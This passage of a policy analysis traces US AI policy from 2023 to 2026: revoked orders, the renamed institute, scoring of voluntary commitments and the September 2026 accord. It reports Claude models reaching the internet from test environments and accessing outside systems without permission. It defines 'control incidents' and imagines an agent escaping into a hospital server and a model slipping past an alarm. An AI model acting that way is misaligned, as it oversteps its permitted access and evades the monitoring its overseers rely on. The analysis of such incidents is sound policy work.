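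The framework was still confidential on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Outsiders know about reviews only from companies that choose to discuss them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework.

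Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, got slightly further. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus announced this on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly". He includes the group's first page and concludes that almost nobody knows what the rules are.

The government could publish the procedure, the categories of risk and the number of models reviewed without revealing the test questions. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because a company that could read the benchmark could train a model to do badly on it, and a list of hacking tasks might be useful to hackers. The companies made the same distinction in their 2023 promise on public reporting.

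### Weights, computing power, marks and bias

**Model weights.** One aim of Trump's 2026 order is to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", which plainly includes protecting model weights from theft. But none of its later sections asks developers to protect their weights or describe how they do so. The order mentions insider risk once, in a condition on the government's access to a company's model. That condition gives companies an assurance about officials, whereas in 2023 the companies had promised to watch their own staff.

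Section 4 helps a little by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That priority would cover a thief who used an AI agent to copy a laboratory's model weights from its servers, but not one who bribed an employee to carry them out on a drive.

**Computing power.** Biden's requirement that companies report large training runs and computing clusters has not been replaced. Neither of Trump's two orders on AI policy contains such a requirement, and neither revives the proposed rules on foreign customers of American cloud firms. Reporting was a security measure as much as a safety one, since it would have shown the government who was training large models and where. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a president could use it to bring the reports back without Congress.

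**Watermarking and provenance** also lost their place in federal policy. Trump revoked Biden's timetable for guidance before its last deadline, and neither the later orders nor the Commerce statement mentions the subject. The 2026 order's section on crime concerns illegal access to computers and crimes that people commit in the course of it, so it wouldn't cover a faked photograph of a flood. Anyone who wants compulsory marking now has to look to California or the European Union.

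The word "bias" was kept, but its meaning changed. In 2023 it referred to problems such as a model ranking people lower because of their names. In Executive Order 14179, Trump calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which suggests that he saw some of the earlier attempts to remove bias as the source of it. The two meanings could conflict. If a developer adjusts a hiring model so that applicants with foreign-sounding names do as well as others, that fixes bias in the 2023 sense, but a critic could accuse the developer of engineering a social agenda.

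The federal programme to address discrimination by biased AI models has ended, but an employer who discriminates through such a model can still be breaking the law. Fewer officials now have instructions to point this out.

### What the public gets to see

Biden's order had already moved test results from public reports to confidential ones, so the public would have learned little from it. Outsiders could still read the research that the centre at NIST published, but that stopped in 2026. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain systems performed. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

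Two former officials told the agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office in the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think the small unit, which has no permanent head, might get more attention and funding if it worked closer to the president. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, because the sources are anonymous and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it.

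Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, described the broader change as an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter. He argued that this approach calls for secrecy and executive discretion and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His description fits the June 2026 order well. The word "trust" survives there only in the order's references to trusted partners, the outsiders whom the government and the companies choose to trust with a model. In July 2023, companies were supposed to earn the public's trust.

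### Loss of control comes back

The 2023 order listed evading human control among the dangers of a dual-use model but did little about it. Lutnick's 2025 description of the centre's work did not mention the danger, apart from covert behaviour in foreign systems. The June 2026 order treats AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) as tools of criminals.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind. The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases where one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's limits or human oversight. Their examples include moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making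 unauthorised payments.

The agencies also distinguished control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The two can overlap, as when a rogue AI agent breaks into another company's network.

Whether an incident is primarily a control incident depends on whether the action was "uninstructed". If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The July 2023 headings left open how to classify a model that copies itself to an outside server. This is now a control incident if the model acts on its own initiative, and an ordinary attack if a hacker told it to. Investigators may still find it hard to learn which happened.

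The content is about safety in the everyday sense. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their controls, and should be able to stop them quickly. They should assess the risks before a training run and start it only when their leadership is satisfied, a condition the 2023 commitments did not include.

The practices are presented entirely as a security matter, however. Two of the three publishers are security agencies, and the practices build on NIST's guidance for handling cyberattacks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented them as progress on the 2025 action plan, which had recommended adding AI to existing incident response. NIST also thought they could strengthen public confidence in secure AI development, which revives a little of the purpose of the 2023 trust heading.

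### The fate of each measure

In the table, a measure is "dropped" if no later federal document covered here restores it, "kept" if the same work continued, "renamed" if the work continued under another name, and "rebuilt" if officials started again with a different design.

| Measure | Under Biden | By November 2026 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber capabilities | Developers report results to the government | The centre at NIST tests; the NSA runs a classified benchmark; companies take part if they wish | Kept, then rebuilt |
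| Testing for biological and chemical weapons | Developers report biological results; agencies develop tests | Part of the centre's stated focus, but outside the 2026 benchmark | Kept, without compulsory reports |
| Testing for nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department tools and the TRAINS Taskforce | The taskforce continues; Lutnick's examples omit the subject | Kept, on thin evidence |
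| Protection of model weights | Developers report how they protect them | An aim in the 2026 order, with no duty on developers | Dropped as a duty |
| Reports on training runs and computing clusters | Thresholds of 10^26 operations per model and 10^20 operations per second per cluster | Nothing | Dropped |
| Watermarking and provenance | Commerce studies methods and writes guidance | Nothing in the later orders | Dropped |
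| Bias | Agencies apply discrimination law to AI | "Ideological bias" is the only kind mentioned | Dropped; the word has a new meaning |
| Public reporting | None required of companies; the institute could publish research | Reviews confidential; the centre has stopped publishing | Dropped |
| Loss of control | An example in a definition, and tests for self-replication | Voluntary practices for "SI control incidents" | Rebuilt |
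| Critical infrastructure | Guidelines that might become compulsory | Software repairs, security tools and a voluntary clearinghouse | Rebuilt around cyber defence |
| The institute | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, then CAISSI | Renamed twice |

Trump's officials dropped the computing reports and companies' duty to describe how they protect model weights, both of which were useful for security. They restored work on loss of control, which fits the everyday meaning of safety better than anything else in the table. The measures they kept and dropped therefore don't divide neatly into security and safety. Each measure with no federal successor would have required companies to disclose something, or protected people from harms too small or too scattered to threaten the state.

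### Counting the words

To show how far the vocabulary moved, the table counts every word containing "safe", "secur" or "trust" in each document, from its title to its last provision, so "cybersecurity" and "trustworthy" both count. Many of these words are in names, such as the Department of Homeland Security or the title of an earlier order, and the number in brackets leaves those out. The row for the 2023 order covers only its title, so it shows the formula but not how often the words recur in the text.

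| Document | "Safe" | "Secur" | "Trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (title only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | 1 (0) | 4 (2) | 1 (0) |
| Commerce statement on CAISI, June 2025 | 2 (0) | 11 (10) | 0 |
| 2026 order | 0 | 23 (15) | 2 (2) |

"Safe" and related words appear in none of the three later documents except in names and titles. Executive Order 14179 contains "safe" and "trustworthy" once each, in the title of the order Trump had revoked. Words containing "secur" become more common from one document to the next, though seven of the fifteen in the 2026 order, not counting names, are "cybersecurity". Both uses of "trust" are in the phrase "trusted partners".

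Some of the word counts are less meaningful than they look. One of the two "secur" words left in Executive Order 14179 is in the phrase "secure a brighter future", where it means "obtain". The documents also differ in length and purpose, and an order about defending computer networks would use "cybersecurity" often under any president.

Word counts also don't show whether a subject was dropped or only renamed. Lutnick's statement uses "safety" only in the centre's old name, yet it commits the centre to tests for chemical weapons, which the Biden White House had put under safety. Conversely, a document could mention safety often without requiring anything.

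The zeros also depend on which documents were chosen. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 commits the companies to adopting safety policies, so including it would probably have produced a count above zero.

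## What companies did with the promises, and the 2026 accord beside them

The 2023 commitments had no legal force, so they remained in place when Trump revoked the order. The fullest assessment of whether companies kept them is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. In September 2026, six companies signed a second set of voluntary promises at the White House, which gave different weight to safety, security and trust.

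### Scoring a vague promise

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. They divided the promise on model weights into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has an insider-threat programme, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. They used seven indicators for public reporting and two for bounties.

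With 16 companies, that made 480 scores. Two authors independently assigned each score, giving a point if the company's own publications contained enough evidence and no point otherwise. The team ignored journalism, leaks and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship model.

The two scorers agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The percentage overstates the scorers' consistency, because two people who each answered "yes" at random half the time would agree in about half the cases. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

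A zero also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without leaving any public evidence.

On average, companies satisfied 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, whereas every other company had signed more than 15 months before. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

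The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues thought the gap was more likely because the promises suited that group's business better. That is plausible, since the White House wrote the promises with those companies in mind.

The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, 20 days before Trump revoked the 2023 order. The scores therefore can't show whether companies changed their behavior after the administration that had collected the promises left office.

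### What companies could show under each heading

The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | Heading | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Safety | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Safety | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | Security | 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Security | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | Trust | 4 | 92% |
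| Public reporting | Trust | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Trust | 4 | 55% |
| AI for social challenges, and training | Trust | 3 | 35% |

In total, companies earned about 64% of the available points under trust, 46% under safety and 24% under security. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method.

Half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark, but Wang and colleagues gave them full marks. Leaving those eight out of the watermarking score lowers the trust total to about 59%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84% for watermarking, more than for any other promise. Six of them are on the steering committee of C2PA, the provenance standards body. Of the other two, Stability AI missed one point and Apple scored zero.

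The scorers treated weight security the opposite way. A company that trained no large models had no valuable weights to guard, but it scored zero unless it published evidence of guarding them. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this promise made little sense for companies that largely don't develop models, and blamed the White House for giving every signatory the same list of promises.

Wang and colleagues also give two different averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%, because they score Palantir inconsistently. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the detailed tables give it all three points. The companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17%) if Palantir scored zero, and 11 (22.9%) if it scored three. The lower figure also fits the text's statements that no company received full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme. Scoring Palantir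 at zero would lower the overall average only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.7%.

Weight security is also the promise companies have the best reason to keep quiet about. Suppose a company's software raises an alarm when anyone copies more than a certain amount of data. If the company published the limit, a thief could stay below it. If it published nothing about its defences, it would score zero, the same as a company that keeps its weights on a shared drive. A low score can therefore reflect either poor protection or discretion, and outsiders can't tell which.

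Wang and colleagues replied that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be compatible with security. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, said they used secure research environments and controlled access. The reply is convincing for disclosures that a measure exists, since a company can say it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme catches people. It is less convincing for disclosures about quality, because a short description of a mediocre programme might earn the same point as a description of a good one.

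Secrecy can't explain why eight companies scored zero on bounties, because a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it. Salesforce referred to its existing bounty programme but got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues also cited research that found companies' policies discouraged outside reports, partly because researchers feared legal action for probing a model. A zero is therefore better evidence of a broken promise for bounties than for the other security promise.

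Under safety, only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming that covered all the risk areas in the July text. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to the institute's consortium. The institute, which the government announced after the first 15 companies had signed, helped those companies keep that part of their promise.

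Among the trust promises, companies did best on those that overlapped with their marketing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which customers want to know. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not get the point for reporting its model's limitations, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Some of the indicators were so broad that almost any helpful step would satisfy them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers credited companies for helpful steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal, so some of the high scores are generous.

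### Whether the promises changed anything

A company can score well without changing its behaviour, since it may already have been doing what it promised. Most of the seven July signatories, for example, were already red-teaming their models internally. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report six months after making such promises, partly so that outsiders could see what the companies had done because of them.

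An earlier check also relied on what companies disclosed about themselves. In July 2024, a year after the original seven companies made their promises, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting to the public. Both studies found little on outside reports.

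Eight companies had publicly described how they met the commitments, but Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta, for instance, claimed to have kept the information-sharing promise by publishing details of its models. The scorers had already credited this under public reporting, and they thought information sharing should go beyond what everyone can read. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists each of its promises and what it has done about it. Critics can use the page to see which action is supposed to satisfy which promise, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept them all.

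Companies have continued to cite the commitments. In June 2026, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* said that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments". It presumably meant the 2023 promises, since companies didn't sign the new ones until three months later. OpenAI was using them as evidence that the parts of a federal safety system already existed. Wang and colleagues' count supports that claim well for OpenAI but much less for many other signatories.

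### The accord of September 2026

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted the accord, one page of text and one of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links part of the accord's text to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission.

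The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a news agency report carried by the Indian newspaper, quotes most of the text. The signatories declared every company responsible for developing its technology "safely and in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Each company then promised four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend.
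- **An internal team.** The team ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Suppose an AI agent that a company is training in a closed test environment finds a badly configured connection and uses it to enter a hospital's server. The internal controls should detect this and stop the agent. If no alarm goes off, the internal team should find out why and repair the alarm. The outside auditor might stage a similar escape to test the repaired alarm, then report to the board committee, which could press managers if the repair was late. The four layers do not include telling the hospital,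 the government or the public.

The weakest point is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the company designed its alarm to catch only large data transfers and a model sent out a small file, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm had worked as intended. To judge whether the alarm was good enough, the auditor would need a standard that the company hadn't written for itself.

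Auditors in other industries often have such standards. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the arrangement with independent testing in banking and health care, where managers are not the only judges of their own controls. It notes that the signatories set no technical standards for the audits and named no auditors. NDTV Profit (2026) adds that they didn't specify who would choose the auditors. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the value of the audits will depend heavily on what those standards and practices require.

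The signatories and the administration differed over what the accord had achieved. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves important questions unanswered.

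### The two sets of promises compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies | Six companies and the president |
| When the checks apply | Major public releases | Training and deployment |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication, bias | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access to systems |
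| Outsiders' role | Help to test models | Assess the company's controls |
| After a bad result | No promise | Company fixes the problem; board committee oversees |
| Theft of model weights | Access limits, insider-threat programme, secure storage | Not in the four layers |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | Not in the four layers |
| Watermarking | Audio and images | Not in the four layers |
| Public reports | For significant new models | Not in the four layers |
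| Penalties | None | None |

All six companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Eleven of the 2023 signatories did not sign the 2026 accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop large models. On Wang and colleagues' indicators, the five returning companies averaged 71% and the eleven others 45%. The White House therefore got new promises mainly from companies that had already documented more of their old ones.

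The accord is stronger on safety than the 2023 promises in several ways. Under it, companies promised to monitor models during training, so the checks apply even to models that never reach the public, and to fix the problems they find. In 2023 they had promised to test for certain abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself, but the accord also covers alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do. Testing abilities alone wouldn't distinguish a model that could break into a hospital's computer systems but never tries unless asked from one that tries on its own initiative.

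The list of risks is shorter than in 2023. It leaves out radiological weapons and, like the 2023 commitments, nuclear weapons. The list is only illustrative, so a company could add both. Bias is missing too. A company that intended its hiring model to be fair could perhaps treat the model as misaligned if it marked down applicants with foreign-sounding names, but the company hasn't promised to look for such a fault.

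The accord contains neither of the 2023 promises listed under security. The companies' new controls mainly address harm their models might do to others, not theft of the models' weights, which one of the 2023 promises covered. If a spy bribed an engineer to carry out a model's weights, that would fall under the 2023 commitments but not obviously under the accord. The omission is surprising because the administration's June order had made protecting American AI from theft one of its aims. The companies may have thought they had enough commercial reason to protect their weights without another promise.

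The companies also gave the public less to read than in 2023. They expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditors' reports go to a board committee, so the public may not learn what the auditors found. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned". In O'Neill's terms, safety could make a company trustworthy, but people would still need evidence of that safety to place their trust well.

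The earlier promises still apply, because the companies meant them to last until regulation took over, and the 2026 accord is voluntary. The five companies that signed both are therefore still committed to watermarking, bounties, public reports and protecting weights. In practice, they may focus more on the newer list, which is shorter and signed by the current president.

Neither document sets penalties, but Arnold & Porter describe several indirect ways the accord might have consequences. Regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceptive practices if it broke its promises. If a listed company materially misled investors about its compliance, the Securities and Exchange Commission could act. A hospital group could write the four layers into its contract with a software supplier, which would bind that supplier even if it had never signed the accord. Courts and insurers might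 eventually treat the layers as normal practice, and a company without an outside auditor could then find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. As with the 2023 promises, it would be easier to prove that a company lacked a board committee than that its controls were not "robust".

### Precise, targeted and verifiable

Wang and colleagues ended by recommending that future commitments be precise about their goal and what evidence would show success, fit each company's role, and be verifiable by the public. They wrote this a year before the accord, so their recommendations are a fair test of it.

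The accord is more precise than the 2023 promises about who should do what. A researcher using Wang and colleagues' method could more easily determine whether a company has an outside auditor and an independent board committee than whether it "empowers" its trust and safety team. The accord is vaguer about quality. The signatories did not define "robust" or "independent", so an auditor that earns most of its income from one AI company might count as independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different examinations.

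The 2026 accord is better targeted, because its six large technology companies have more in common than the 16 earlier signatories did. It still doesn't fully fit Nvidia, which develops models but is mainly a chip maker, because the four layers don't cover the sale or security of Nvidia's chips. In its 2024 voluntary commitments on sexual abuse images, the White House tried a more tailored approach and gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks because they run different platforms.

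The text also extends beyond the signatories, to every company "training and deploying frontier models". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that many more companies deploy such models than train them. A bank that uses a frontier model to answer customers can monitor the model in its own systems, but not during training. If the phrase refers only to companies that do both, the bank is not covered. If it also refers to companies that only deploy models, those companies couldn't carry out part of the first layer.

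The accord is weakest on verification. Nobody monitored the 2023 promises either, but companies committed to public reports, which gave Wang and colleagues much of their evidence. The accord provides for more checking inside each company, by people who can see things outside researchers can't, but a researcher who repeated the 2025 study on the accord might find little to score. Simple additions could have helped, such as publishing the auditor's name, the scope of each audit and the number of problems still unfixed. These would reveal little to a thief. A report after six months, as Wang and colleagues suggested, would be due at the end of March 2027.

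### After the signing

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Crowell & Moring, its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission could bring a case against a company that broke its public promises, so Ferguson would help shape the government's AI policy and also decide whether to enforce the companies' promises.

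The companies' plan to write standards together also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Rivals usually run less antitrust risk by agreeing on how to test for faults than by agreeing on how fast to release products, but an agreement to release no model before a lengthy audit could count as both.

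State governments may supply some of what the accord lacks. In October, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could help settle which auditors are credible. Illinois already requires safety audits. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, and would turn much of the accord into law. The signatories conceded only that codifying the steps "may make sense" over time.

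On 2 November, Arnold & Porter still listed the companies' standards among the developments to watch. Five days later, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* relayed a report that the government would rely on AI companies' assurances until it could assess advanced systems independently.

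## Did the three-part wording make safety easier to drop?

By late 2026 federal officials were again testing AI models for hacking and weapons risks, but their earlier work on bias, watermarking and public reporting had no successor. The wording of the 2023 formula might explain the difference. The argument has four premises:

1. The formula presented safety and security as separate items.
2. Neither word had a definition.
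3. Officials could describe the testing that both administrations wanted entirely as security.
4. The rest of what stood under safety and trust had no such description, so it lost its place.

If all four are true, the wording made it politically easier to drop some safety checks and keep others. Suppose a senator asks in 2025 whether anyone still checks if chatbots help people grow pathogens. An official can answer that the government does this as a matter of biosecurity, and nobody has to discuss hiring software that marks down foreign-sounding names. If one word had covered both kinds of check, the official would have had to explain why the government dropped one and kept the other.

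The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2025 with different wording. It consists mostly of what officials said and when, which measures survived, and what the British government did with a different label.

### The argument in print

Paulo Carvao, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former IBM executive, came close to this argument the day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the AI Safety Institute's new name. He wrote that security covers the technical and operational side of AI, while safety can also include the "sociotechnical" side, roughly how AI systems affect people and institutions. He described that side as "clearly out of fashion" under Trump. Carvao liked the change's emphasis on standards and wanted Congress to fund the renamed centre permanently, but he wondered whether security would be enough for a safe future.

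A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) took a harder line in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They saw the new name as a sign that the administration now cared more about speed and competition than about reducing risk. They thought a focus on security was measurable but "potentially narrow", whereas safety implied a commitment to minimise harm and account for long-term risks.

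Both articles support the idea that security is the narrower word and that officials preferred it. But neither mentions the 2023 formula, and in both, priorities changed before the wording did. The claim that the formula itself made safety easier to drop is therefore an inference from the documents and from what happened to the measures afterwards.

### Did the formula keep safety and security apart?

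The July 2023 commitments gave safety and security separate headings. The October order put them in one section, and the Biden White House continued to pair them. In January 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) credited the order with strengthening "AI safety and security", then listed privacy, equity and civil rights, and consumers and workers as further subjects.

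The order was easiest to cut between "safety and security" and everything else, because most of its work on bias was outside the section on safety and security. An official who wanted to end the guidance on biased tenant-screening software could have removed the section on civil rights and kept all of the section on safety and security, without separating "safety" from "security."

The institute at NIST used "safety" more broadly. According to Carvao, its strategic vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. Lutnick removed the word, in this broad sense, from the institute's name in June 2025, and he could have done so without the three-part formula.

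So the premise is true of the companies' promises, which Trump left alone, but only weakly true of the order, which he revoked.

### What a definition would have changed

Neither document defined safety or security, so this premise is true, but its importance is less clear. If Biden's order had included a careful definition of safety, covering accidents and unfair results as well as weapons, Trump would have revoked it along with the rest of the order, and only a definition in a statute would have survived.

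The missing definition of security may have mattered more, because a vague word can be stretched to cover what another word meant. In February 2025, for example, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks with "security implications". In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) justified having the institute test both open and closed models on the grounds that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from".

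However, vagueness doesn't push officials in any particular direction. Kyle used "security" to cover more than a layman might expect. Four months later, Lutnick used it for a shorter list of risks, which dealt with a system's own behaviour mostly in foreign AI. No definition limited how either man used the word, so the difference must come from what each government wanted.

### Weapons testing under a security label

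The premise about testing is the best supported. The July 2023 text had already called biological and cyber risks "national security concerns", and Biden also presented the order as partly a security measure. On the day he signed it, he told Congress in a letter (White House, *House Document 118-75*, 2023) that it took additional steps to deal with the national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

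The institute's supporters used the same description when it was in danger. In February, Fortune (2025) reported fears that job cuts at NIST would gut the institute. Green-Lowe, a critic of the cuts, said they would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cutting costs at the agency "a gift to China". Neither argument relies on the word "safety".

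The institute survived, though Axios reported a few months later that it had narrowly avoided major cuts. Describing its work as security may have protected it, but its survival doesn't prove this. It may also have survived because it was small and cheap, and because OpenAI wanted to keep something like it.

Carson's vocabulary changed too. When Britain renamed its institute, MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quoted him as saying that "security and safety are issues that go hand in hand". When Lutnick renamed the American one, Carson's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted him as saying that innovation and security must go hand in hand. He may not have changed his mind, since an advocate who wants to influence an administration has a reason to use its vocabulary.

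Treating the loss of the word "safety" as a loss of protection overstates what the public lost, because the tests can continue without the word.

### What had no security description

Bias fits the last premise well, because it is hard to present as a threat to the state. The British government made the same distinction. Its institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle told the committee chair that his department was addressing both through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce bias and discrimination. Britain moved the work on bias to another office, whereas the US federal programme ended.

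Public reporting fits too, since security work gives officials reasons for secrecy that they can easily extend to a whole report.

A security description was not enough to save a measure. Watermarking has an obvious one, because people use fake images and voices for fraud, which the British institute counts as a security matter, but the later federal orders omit watermarking. The duties to report large training runs and to describe how companies protect model weights also lapsed, although both served security.

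Loss of control is the hardest case for this argument. It can happen without a human enemy, so by this argument it should have disappeared along with bias. In the United States it mostly did in 2025. But when Kyle changed his institute's name to "Security", he still warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A statement to Parliament that day, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), makes the same point.

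American officials caught up in October 2026, when NIST and two security agencies published their practices for control incidents. That month Trump's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report on the conservative news site RedState, says the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last phrase uses none of the formula's three words.

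Officials in both countries could therefore find a place for loss of control once they took it seriously. In 2025 the obstacle in Washington was probably that officials doubted the danger or gave it low priority, not that they lacked a word for it.

Judged by the July 2023 headings, officials came closer to keeping safety and dropping security. They revived testing, which had been listed under safety. The two promises listed under security were protecting weights and paying outsiders who report flaws, and the later orders don't require companies to do either.

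### The order fell whole, and Trump had promised it would

A defender of the argument also has to explain why Trump revoked the whole 2023 order rather than only the parts that concerned safety. The order is the 59th of 78 entries in the Federal Register's text of the revocation, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section gives diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" as Trump's reasons for the whole list, and doesn't include AI among them.

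Some orders on that list were cancelled even though they mentioned security. The West Bank order had "Peace, Security, and Stability" in its title, and another included a promise of American leadership on "Global Health and Security". The word "safe" wasn't a problem in itself, since the same opening section uses it in a promise to make the nation "united, fair, safe, and prosperous again".

Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security also had the formula in its title, but it was not on the list. Instead, Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The two titles had similar wording, so the documents were treated differently because of their type.

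Trump had also promised to cancel the order long before he returned to office. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him telling an Iowa rally in December 2023, after Biden signed the order, that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech "on Day One". Fortune (2024) also reports that he first signalled his plans soon after the signing. In July 2024 the platform of the Republican Party (2024) made the pledge party policy. It calls the order "dangerous" and says it hinders innovation and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In its place the party proposed AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

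The platform doesn't attack the word "safety", and even uses it in the next heading after the passage on AI, "Expanding Freedom, Prosperity and Safety in Space". Some critics on the right objected instead to making AI policy by executive order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree", according to the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. That objection didn't depend on the order's wording, and would presumably have applied to one called "Secure AI" as well.

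The wording can't have made the revocation easier, because Trump had promised it within about two months of the signing and then carried it out in a list that never discusses AI. But it could have made safety easier to drop in the next stage, when officials had to review everything agencies had done under the order and decide what to keep.

### Britain changed the label too

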